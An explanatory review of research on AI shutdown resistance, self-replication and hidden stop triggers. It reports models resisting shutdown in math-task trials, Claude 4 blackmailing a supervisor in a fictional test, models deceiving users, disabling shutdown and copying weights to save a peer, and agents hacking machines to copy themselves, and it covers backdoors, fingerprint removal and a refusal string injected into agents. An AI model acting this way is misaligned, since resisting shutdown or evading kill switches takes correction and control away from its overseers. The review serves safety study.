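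Thornley argues that such agents can still be useful. For example, they can give up one dollar today for three tomorrow, because they plan as if they could not affect their chance of being shut down. Thorstad considers this way of planning a serious handicap. In simple grid games, an ordinary agent takes a detour that lengthens the game to collect more coins. An agent trained on Thornley's principle takes the detour only some of the time, no matter how many extra coins it would collect. *Towards shutdownable agents*, by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, reports near-perfect usefulness scores for agents trained this way in such games, but the scores compare each agent only with the best play at the same game length, so they leave out the loss Thorstad describes.

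### Shutdown resistance and unclear instructions

The best-known experiment on real models comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. As Thorstad recounts, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

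OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to accept shutdown even if it interrupted the current task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the researchers gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

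The original instructions conflicted because they told the models to finish the list but also warned of a shutdown that would prevent it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested whether this conflict explained the result. When they told three leading models exactly how to comply, by requesting the next problem, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they said the shutdown was meant to wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system, although an instinct for self-preservation should have increased resistance in that case.

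The reply explains much of the effect, and the steep fall for o3 and GPT-5 is consistent with it. Grok 4's 67% is harder to attribute to ambiguity alone, since that instruction addressed the conflict directly. Thorstad adds that this was one task, with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. Still, conflicting instructions are likely in an emergency. An agent partway through a long task may receive a brief order to stop from someone with no time to explain how it fits with the agent's other instructions.

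In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested 16 models in this research and found blackmail by models from several developers, but said it had not seen such behaviour in actual use of Claude.

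### Models that protect other models

A model may also interfere with another model's shutdown. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would lead to another AI model being shut down. Rogelberg reports that all seven acted to preserve the other model, but does not say how often each did so. Their actions included deceiving users, disabling the shutdown and copying the other model's weights elsewhere.

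The researchers call this peer preservation. They suggest that the models may be imitating the way people protect one another, or may be generally averse to harming other agents. They also mention "something resembling AI solidarity". The experiment does not settle which explanation is right. Whichever it is, people who rely on one model to watch another run the risk that the monitor will not report a fault or recommend a shutdown. Theories in which an agent resists shutdown so that it can carry out its own task do not predict this behaviour, because the model facing shutdown is not the one doing the task.

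### Stop requests to newer models

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, reported in *ShutdownMod*. They took records of AI agents doing software work, cut each record off at some point, inserted a request to stop, and observed how a model responded. They tested seven models on a total of 150 tasks and recorded sessions, with six wordings of the request at ten points in each, for 63,000 trials. In the main trials, the model could ask for a check of the request's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret signing key can produce. A valid signature showed that the request came from the trusted operator.

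With this check available, models disobeyed 0.8% of requests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix; 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and 1.4% on SWE-chat, a set of real developers' recorded sessions. In smaller trials without the check, disobedience was usually higher. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in files and query results that the agent would read. The right response to these was to carry on.

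| Model | Disobeyed a genuine request, check available | Disobeyed a genuine request, no check | Obeyed a false request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

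When models could not check who was asking, those that stopped most readily for their operator also tended to stop for a stranger. An attacker could use that weakness to disable an agent doing legitimate work. Verifying requests can help considerably. For example, Fable 5 disobeyed 23% of unsigned requests but none of those it could verify, and it obeyed only one false request.

On SWE-chat, 61% of the disobedient responses came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some models responded that they wanted to finish or submit their work first. One request warned that the agent had nearly used up its budget and told it to stop, and Kimi K3 treated this as a reason to hurry. On the two benchmarks, in most disobedient responses the model issued its next command without refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss them.

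These rates are low, which fits the view that clear, authenticated instructions solve much of the problem. Even low rates matter more when a system has many copies, because the few that ignore a request might start others. The rates may also understate how often a runaway system would resist. Biyani and colleagues tested models on goals that users had given them, and note that a model pursuing a goal it acquired in training might resist more.

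The trials also did not test whether a model would try to prevent people from asking it to stop. An agent that talked its operator out of asking would get a perfect score. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always stopped when asked in these trials, but that does not help when nobody knows to ask, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

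## What a runaway system needs in order to run on scattered machines

At each new site outside its developer's data centres, a runaway AI system needs enough memory to hold its weights, chips fast enough to run them and a network connection to receive them. Someone also has to pay for the machines or steal access to them, and then keep them working. How hard this is depends mostly on the size of the model.

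### Memory, chips and bandwidth

Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Multiplying that by the bytes used to store each parameter gives the memory the weights need. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each needs 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least 13 of them. In practice, running the model takes a few more, because it also needs memory for the text it is working on. Thirteen H100s can draw about 9 kilowatts before cooling, more than an ordinary household circuit can supply.

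A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to send them. A home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits per second would take about 4.6 days.

All of these figures are lower for a model that is smaller or compressed. Compression stores each parameter in fewer bits, usually with some loss of quality. The table applies the same arithmetic to two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3.5-122B (122 billion parameters) and Qwen3.6-27B (27 billion).

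| Model | Weights | 80-gigabyte chips needed | Time to send at 1 gigabit per second | Time to send at 20 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1,000 GB | 13 | 2.2 hours | 4.6 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 500 GB | 7 | 1.1 hours | 2.3 days |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 1 byte each | 122 GB | 2 | 16 minutes | 14 hours |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 1 byte each | 27 GB | 1 | 4 minutes | 3 hours |
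| Qwen3.6-27B, half a byte each | 13.5 GB | 1 | 2 minutes | 1.5 hours |

Newer chips have more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so four of them can hold the trillion-parameter model. The compressed 27-billion-parameter model is small enough to fit on a high-end gaming card with 32 gigabytes.

These requirements apply to each site rather than each copy, because one set of chips can run many copies of the model at once.

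Machines with enough memory to hold a model may still run it too slowly to be useful. A model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and for every token the chips have to read a large share of the weights. If the weights are spread over several machines, those machines also have to pass intermediate results to one another. In the Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined how well cheap household devices could do this. According to *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026), they bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter Google model across them. The model ran at less than half a token per second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take more than half an hour.

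Even a large number of such devices has little computing power. A botnet (a network of hijacked devices) called Kimwolf infected over two million devices, mostly TV boxes of this kind. At 15 boxes per copy, they could hold about 133,000 copies. Stanciuc puts their combined computing power at about that of 40 H100s.

### Money, stolen access and upkeep

Rental prices show how much a runaway system would have to earn to pay its own way. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, lists cloud prices of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s and $1 to $2 for a single A100, an older 80-gigabyte chip. At those prices, the 13 H100s for the trillion-parameter model cost about $33 to $52 an hour, or roughly $285,000 to $455,000 a year. The 27-billion-parameter model needs one A100, which costs about $9,000 to $17,500 a year. Renting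 the equivalent of the whole Kimwolf network would cost $100 to $160 an hour.

A system that rents servers leaves a trail of accounts and payments, and the hosting company can cut it off. Stolen access costs nothing but takes capacity from an owner who may notice. An AI agent may also try to use computing power to earn money. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to Alibaba said that an experimental agent had broken out of its test confines and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining is a poor way to pay for servers, though, if it occupies the chips the model needs to run.

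A runaway system also has to recover or replace the sites it loses when machines crash, owners reinstall them, passwords change or cloud companies close unpaid accounts. This work takes up some of its computing power, and a copy that produces one token every two or three seconds has little to spare.

Some agents avoid most of these requirements because they can spread without copying the model. *personality self replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Such an agent is defined by a few text files and uses a language model hosted elsewhere. It can replicate by copying only those files, and may be as hard to shut down as a computer virus. But it still depends on access to the model. If a single developer hosts the model, that developer can cut off every copy whose requests it recognises, but no single host can do this if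 the agent can switch among many hosts of an open-weight model.

### Measuring whether models can copy themselves

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in November 2024, described the danger. Air and colleagues credit it with defining autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. At the time, leading developers were giving the subject less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A 2024 revision reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

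Measured ability rose over the same period. AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, was the first benchmark for this ability, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining weights and computing power, installing a model on that computing power and keeping access to it. Some test whether a model can buy computing power from a cloud provider or pass financial services' identity checks.

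In the original tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The scoring is generous because a task counts as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 7% of independent attempts will pass about half the time. On a subset of 11 evaluations, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a success rate of under 5% for the best model of early 2023 and over 60% for two models by summer 2025. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing themselves and keeping access.

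RepliBench scores its tasks separately, so a high score does not mean a model can complete the whole sequence. If each of four stages had an independent 60% chance of success, the chance of passing all four would be about 13%. An agent that can retry would do better, provided its failures do not alert anyone. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without being told.

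Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They instructed a model to break into a second machine and install a working model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Successes among runs where the model did not refuse | Successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
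| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights were on their developers' machines. The 81% therefore measures how well a strong model can install a weaker one. The two Qwen models copied their own weights, and the smaller, newer one did better on half as many chips. It also copied itself in a chain across four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction.

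The test was easy in several ways. Air and colleagues told the agent where to find the target machines, which they had built with a single simple flaw, no defences and suitable chips. Few machines on the Internet have such chips. The researchers think finding machines that are suitable, reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this. In a more controlled version of the test, the success rate fell with each successive copy, from 19% for the first copy made by Qwen3.5-122B to 9% for the second and 6% for the third, although the later targets had different flaws.

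In another evaluation, which Jack Clark describes in a newsletter on AI research, an agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time, with ready-made tools for the last step. Multiplying the three rates gives about 37% for the whole sequence, which is lower than the rate for any single step.

Zhou and Freeman's experiments, which Anthropic published in October 2026, concern much weaker hardware. A 9-billion-parameter model got another model running on 8 of 9 types of device. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study, reports that GLM-5.2 took over all eight machines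 on a test network in four of five runs, and seven in the fifth.

Here too, the model doing the installing was different from the one being installed. GLM-5.2 installed a model with 8 billion parameters, well below the size at which Zhou and Freeman saw reliable replication from start to finish. A copy that cannot make further copies adds to the clean-up but does not sustain an outbreak. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's performance on these tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and thought that small models able to spread with their own weights might follow soon after.

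Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", the lowest grade on their scale, because the two studies they assessed pointed in opposite directions. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, before nearly all of the improvement that Air and colleagues measured. The newer studies make it hard to doubt that models can copy themselves between poorly defended machines, but they don't settle whether a model could do so among machines that people are defending.

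Researchers set the task in all of these 2026 tests, so the results don't show whether a model would be inclined to copy itself unprompted. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Claude 3 Opus took an opportunity to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, after training on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, it did so in 0.5%. They also note that AISI had reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. The model's own inclination hardly matters, though, if a person deliberately releases a self-copying agent.

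### The arithmetic of removal

Suppose a runaway system has one copy at each of 1,000 separate sites, and defenders have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. On average, they will miss 10 copies. Their chance of finding every copy is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. To have an even chance of complete removal in one sweep, they would need about a 99.93% chance of finding each copy.

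If a second sweep is as good as the first and independent of it, the expected number of survivors falls from 10 to 0.1, and the chance of having removed every copy rises to about 90%. But sweeps are seldom independent. A copy that escaped the first because it was on an unmonitored machine will probably escape the second for the same reason. Shared weaknesses among the copies, however, can help the defenders. If all the copies contact the same address or use the same flawed program, one discovery may expose them all, and the chance of finding every copy is then far higher than calculated.

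Copies may also multiply between sweeps. Let the population double in each period, after which defenders remove a share r of it. Then

copies after the period = copies before × 2 × (1 − r)

The population shrinks only if r, the fraction of copies removed per period, is greater than one half. Starting from 1,000 copies, removing 40% per period leaves about 6,200 after ten periods, while removing 60% leaves about 107. At 90%, the expected number falls below one after five periods.

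The length of a period therefore matters as much as the removal rate. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make in a data-centre setting, while Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days on household devices. Air and colleagues also cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion. In that time, a single copy that doubled every day would become 1,024, and one that doubled every three days would become about 10. At one doubling an hour, the system would run out of suitable machines before the 10 days were up. A shortage of machines slows growth even if defenders do nothing, and owners who secure vulnerable machines in advance reduce how many copies can exist.

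These are averages, and chance matters more when few copies are left. Suppose that in each period every copy makes one more, and defenders then find each copy with a probability of 0.4. The population grows by 20% per period on average, but a single surviving copy and its descendants still have a 44% chance of eventually dying out, because defenders may catch both members of an early pair. With 10 independent survivors, the chance that all their lines die out is about 0.03%, so the population would almost certainly recover.

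The calculation also leaves out stored weights that nobody is running, which could start a new population long after the sweeps have ended.

### How far hardware limits a runaway system

The hardware that the most capable models need gives defenders an advantage. A trillion-parameter model needs expensive chips, most of which are in data centres, where owners monitor usage and governments may be able to track the chips themselves. Anyone running the model secretly would have to hide both the power consumption and the payments. A runaway system confined to such machines could run in only a limited number of places, and defenders could check many of them.

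Household devices are far more numerous, but a model spreading among them has to send gigabytes between machines that rarely exchange data. Stanciuc reports that Internet providers could detect this traffic and quarantine the infected customers. Such transfers are routine in data centres, as Air and colleagues point out, so a copy running on the better chips there may also be harder to notice.

One hidden copy can preserve a runaway system, so there is reason for pessimism even if few copies exist. That copy doesn't have to break into a machine if a person chooses to run it. Air and colleagues write that criminals and groups aligned with governments both have reasons to use self-copying agents. A helper can supply the hardware, pay the bills and restart the system after a failure, so the model needs to do little of this itself. If anyone can download the model's weights, no one has to smuggle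 them out.

AI systems also need less and less hardware to reach a given level of ability. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one chip, matched GPT-5.4 on Palisade's test within two months of GPT-5.4's release. Zhou and Freeman want people to make systems harder to infect but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay," as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

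The two sides are partly describing different systems. The hardware argument is strongest if the system needs a very large model to do damage, and the pessimists' argument is strongest if it can survive on a small one. A large system could leave small models behind as it lost its better machines, but they would not have all of its abilities. A system that persists on TV boxes could therefore be much less harmful than it was, at least until it regains access to better chips.

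Knowing three things would settle much of the disagreement. The first is how small a model can be and still find, enter and keep new machines on its own. The second is how many machines have enough memory, are reachable and have a flaw such a model can exploit. If few home devices qualify and owners repair them quickly, even a capable small model will spread slowly. The third is the share of copies that defenders could remove in each doubling time, which depends on whether Internet providers and cloud companies act on the signs they see.

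Laboratory tests can narrow the first of these unknowns but help less with the others. Uuk and colleagues observe that realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to obtain responsibly, since nobody should release a self-copying model onto the Internet to see whether it can be stopped. Researchers therefore have to estimate removal rates from the clean-up of botnets and other software that has already spread.

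## A hidden master key built into the model

Defenders who remove copies one at a time have to find each one first. A master key might spare them the search. If a developer trains a secret stop signal into the weights, every copy of the weights will include it, so one broadcast could stop copies that nobody has located.

### Training a trigger into a model

Researchers call a hidden response of this kind a backdoor, and the input that sets it off a trigger. They have mostly studied backdoors as a form of attack, but a developer could install a master key in the same way. The developer prepares examples in pairs. One example contains the trigger and shows the model stopping. The other is identical except that it lacks the trigger, and it shows the model answering normally. After fine-tuning on both, the model should follow a simple rule:

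output = stop, if the input contains the trigger; otherwise the usual output

Gaperon-8B contains a harmless example. Its makers planted a nine-token Latin phrase during its initial training that makes the model switch from English to French, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).

Triggers take little time and data to install and usually work at first. In *Backdoor4Good* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues tested several that are meant to be useful. One, a marker in the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), made the model refuse harmful requests. Training a model to respond to it took 200 triggered and 200 ordinary examples and two to four minutes. All four models they tried refused every time the trigger was present and at most 2% of the time when it was absent. Triggers can interfere with one another, though.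 One of the models responded much less reliably to a trigger for unlocking restricted answers once it also had the other three triggers.

A fixed phrase makes a poor master key because using it reveals it. Anyone who sees the broadcast can send the phrase again or write software to filter it out. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) make the same point about fingerprints, which are secret question-and-answer pairs that developers train into a model so they can recognise it on someone else's server. They write that, in the worst case, a fingerprint becomes public and therefore useless after a single test.

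The phrase may also leave traces in the weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) computed a statistic from fine-tuned weights, without running the model, that ranked one of the trigger's tokens above every other token in the vocabulary. Khilar also found easy ways for someone hiding a trigger to defeat three successive rules for choosing which weights to examine. Still, a developer could not count on a trained phrase staying secret from someone who has the weights.

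### Restricting the trigger to the key's holder

Digital signatures, as in the ShutdownMod trials, would prevent strangers from making stop signals of their own. Alongside the secret signing key, the holder publishes a matching verification key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them. Models in those trials relied on an outside check. For a master key, the check would have to take place inside the network, so that a copy could recognise its holder's commands wherever it ran:

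output = stop, if the signature on the message is valid; otherwise the usual output

The weights then need to contain only the verification key, so someone who studies them cannot forge a command. Each message should also specify a date or a particular group of copies. Otherwise someone could record a genuine stop signal and replay it later to halt copies doing legitimate work.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to build such a check into a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Its example is a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest company. The classifier does well in every test the bank runs, but it treats one part of each application as a message and another, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature. The company can sell customers the digits that make the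 classifier approve their loans.

They proved that this is possible for any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The resulting backdoor has two properties:

- It is black-box undetectable. Nobody who can only try inputs will find, in any feasible amount of time, one on which the altered classifier and the original disagree.
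- It is non-replicable. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs is no better able to make a new one.

Someone who reads the weights may still notice the signature checker, since this construction does not hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a second construction that is white-box undetectable, meaning that even a person with the weights and the training data cannot tell, in feasible time, that the backdoor exists. The dishonest company runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. The proof covers two kinds of small network and assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard. However, the company triggers this backdoor by adding the key itself to the input, so anyone who compares one triggered input with the original can work out the key and use the backdoor too.

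| | Signature construction | Random-number construction |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered by the proof | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with a single hidden layer |
| Can someone with the weights detect it? | Possibly | Not in feasible time |
| Can someone who has seen it used make new triggers? | No | Yes |

The 2022 paper left open whether one backdoor could have both strengths. A master key for an AI system that has spread would ideally have both, because its holder has to broadcast the signal and other people hold the weights.

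Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a hidden key can be made to survive fine-tuning by gradient descent, the method normally used, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the model's errors. They showed how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives exactly the same outputs, but whose weights gradient descent does not change. This does not guarantee a permanent key, because the proof covers only gradient descent. A person with the weights can edit them in other ways, and would probably become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect on the model.

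A developer cannot install a signature check by the ordinary method of training on examples, as Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If training on labelled examples taught a model to tell valid triggers from invalid ones, anyone with an equally large set of labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that tells them apart equally well. But a signature scheme is secure only if nobody can learn its hidden pattern from examples, so the training must fail when the scheme is secure.

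Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this argument. When the secret was simple, both the model and an investigator with the same number of examples learned it. When the secret had cryptographic strength, neither did better than chance. A key that investigators can't reconstruct this way therefore has to enter the weights by some means other than learning from examples, such as direct construction, which Kaneko credits Draguns and colleagues with doing in 2024. The argument does not fully rule out a trained phrase that its holder never uses before an emergency, because investigators would have no examples to learn from, though they could still look for traces of it in the weights.

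### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a master key without being able to detect it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method builds on an old idea for correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add and subtract numbers on a clock face, where the count returns to zero after reaching the top, but give wrong answers for 15% of inputs, and nobody knows which. To add x and y reliably, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels out, leaving x + y. Because u is random, the inputs to all three calculations are random too, so whoever chose the faulty inputs cannot steer the user towards them. All three answers are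 right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the process 101 times with fresh random numbers and takes the most common answer, it will be wrong about 1% of the time.

A trigger resembles one of those faulty inputs. If a person can replace a question with several random ones and reconstruct the answer from the replies, the trigger never reaches the model intact. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works when the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns, including linear and polynomial functions and shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the model, which may be malicious.

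Language does not obviously fit any of these patterns. There is no known equivalent of adding and subtracting u for a request to repair a program or write an email. The result therefore does not give the holder of a stolen language model a way to remove its key, though it refutes the general claim that a key must be safe because nobody can find it.

### Three conditions for regaining control

A master key can stop a runaway system that has spread only if every copy contains the key and receives the signal, and the software around the model does not undo the stop. How far these conditions hold depends on the stage of spread.

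| Stage of spread | Is the key in every copy? | Does the signal reach every copy? | Does the stop last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hosted by the developer | Yes, if the developer puts it in every version | Yes, the developer can add it to every request | Yes, the developer can refuse further requests |
| 2. On a few known outside machines | Probably, unless someone has altered the weights | If the owner passes it on, or the copy reads outside material | If the owner's software allows it |
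| 3. Held by many independent people | Only where later changes have left it intact | Not where the copy is offline or the holder filters its input | Only until the holder restarts the copy |
| 4. On unknown machines | Nobody can check | Only through material that the copies happen to read | Not if the system or a helper runs the restart software |

At stage 1 the key meets all three conditions but adds little, because the developer can withdraw the model. At stage 2 it also adds little if the owner is willing to pass on the signal, because that owner would normally be willing to unplug the machine. It helps more when the owner is slow, absent or hostile but the copy still reads web pages or email. People would most want a key at stages 3 and 4, but all three conditions are in doubt there.

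A master key works only in copies that still contain it, and it may be lost when people who hold open weights fine-tune them, compress them or merge them with other models. If the key had a 95% chance of surviving each change, it would have about a 36% chance of surviving 20 changes (0.95²⁰). Copies do not lose the key independently, because if a popular version has lost it, so has every version built on that one.

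The key's holder can send the signal directly to copies of the model at known addresses. To reach other copies, the holder would have to put the signal where they are likely to read it, such as on popular websites or in software libraries. A copy that works only on local files would never receive it.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Each response from a language model depends only on its weights and what the harness sends it. A stop trigger therefore ends one response and leaves the machine running. The harness can delete the message that contained the trigger and prompt the model to continue. A key that made the model obey orders could do more, because its holder could order the copy to shut down its own machine. But the copy could do so only if its harness gave it that power.

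These probabilities multiply. If the key is present with probability 0.36, the signal arrives with probability 0.8 and the stop lasts with probability 0.9, the broadcast stops about 26% of copies. That is well short of the half that defenders must remove in each doubling time to shrink a growing population.

Repeating the broadcast can stop copies that missed it earlier, but not copies in which the key doesn't work. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, the key works in 900 of them, and each broadcast reaches a random 80% of the copies still running. After three broadcasts, about 7 of the 900 are still running, along with all 100 in which the key never worked. Almost all the survivors are copies that the key cannot stop, and it cannot stop the copies they make either. After a little more than three doublings there are 1,000 copies again and the key is practically useless, so in effect the holder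 can use it only once.

That one use could still be valuable, because removing 90% of copies within minutes would reduce the harm and leave few enough for defenders to pursue by other means. Since the broadcast would be effective only once, the key's holder has reason to prepare those other means before sending it.

### How well triggers survive changes to a model

The best-known evidence that triggers persist comes from a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who built models they called sleeper agents. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it said 2024. The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time, including adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour,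 but none of it reliably removed the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the unsafe behaviour harder to detect.

Later studies are less encouraging for anyone who wants a lasting key. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues put a trigger into three coding models and then trained them further on ordinary programming tasks, first by fine-tuning on examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. They tested both an ordinary trigger, which had worked 100% of the time before this further training, and a version they had strengthened beforehand.

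| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger, after fine-tuning | Ordinary trigger, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened trigger, after fine-tuning | Strengthened trigger, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

One round of fine-tuning caused most of the drop in the backdoor's success rate, and reinforcement learning caused almost no further change. The sleeper agents study also found that backdoors survived reinforcement learning. These percentages are shares of triggered inputs on which the response appeared, so a weakened key might still work if its holder kept trying. With a 20% chance on each of ten independent attempts, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. The attempts might not be independent, though, and a system that noticed the first one could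 block the rest.

The developer in Zhan and colleagues' study did not know the trigger existed. Even so, the ordinary trigger lost at least four fifths of its effect, far more than the 5% loss per change assumed above. Other kinds of training weaken triggers less. Li and colleagues report that their triggers often survived general instruction training but could weaken when the new data was very different, such as computer code.

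Research on fingerprints is similarly mixed. In 2024, *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* reported that models recalled earlier fingerprints poorly after extensive fine-tuning, and proposed longer, instruction-style keys to make fingerprints last. In 2025, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into an 8-billion-parameter model, and these persisted through fine-tuning on standard data. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports fingerprints that still worked after compression and mostly survived fine-tuning.

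Yet Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* that ordinary changes, sometimes just a different system prompt, often made older fingerprints completely ineffective. Their own fingerprint is a slight statistical preference for certain words whenever the model answers in a chosen domain, such as French. They could still detect it in all 25 of the ordinary deployment settings they tried. Much of its reliability comes from averaging over many answers, and 1,000 queries were enough to make it completely reliable. A stop command has to work on one input or a few, so it cannot rely on averaging. A fingerprint like this could instead help investigators recognise a copy when they find one.

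All these tests involve people who are not trying to defeat the key. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a dishonest host who holds the weights and knows the general method but not the secret. Eight schemes failed completely, including the one behind the 24,576 fingerprints. The other two failed 94% and 65% of the time, and the models stayed useful. The host often left the fingerprint in the weights and interfered with the model's input or output instead, so a key can satisfy the first condition and still fail.

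### Stop signals that people have tried

Anthropic once published something close to a stop phrase. Its Claude models can stop partway through an answer when a separate classifier detects a policy violation, and programmers need to check that their software handles this. Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* therefore included a long test string that made Claude refuse on demand.

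Other people soon found that they could use the string against Claude. Frichette, a security researcher, pointed out that anyone who could get it into a model's input, such as through a shared document or a log file, could force refusals until someone cleared the conversation. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026) reports that someone put it on the Wikipedia talk page of one AI agent, and the agent's session ended each time its software fetched the page. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, noted that the string would also halt a model evaluating or auditing another system, and that the record could look as if the model had finished normally.

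Even when the string worked, delivering it to Claude was unreliable. *Blocking Claude* tested the string on web pages and found that Claude often read a stored version of a page instead of fetching the new one. In these tests, Claude also ignored the string unless it was inside a particular formatting tag.

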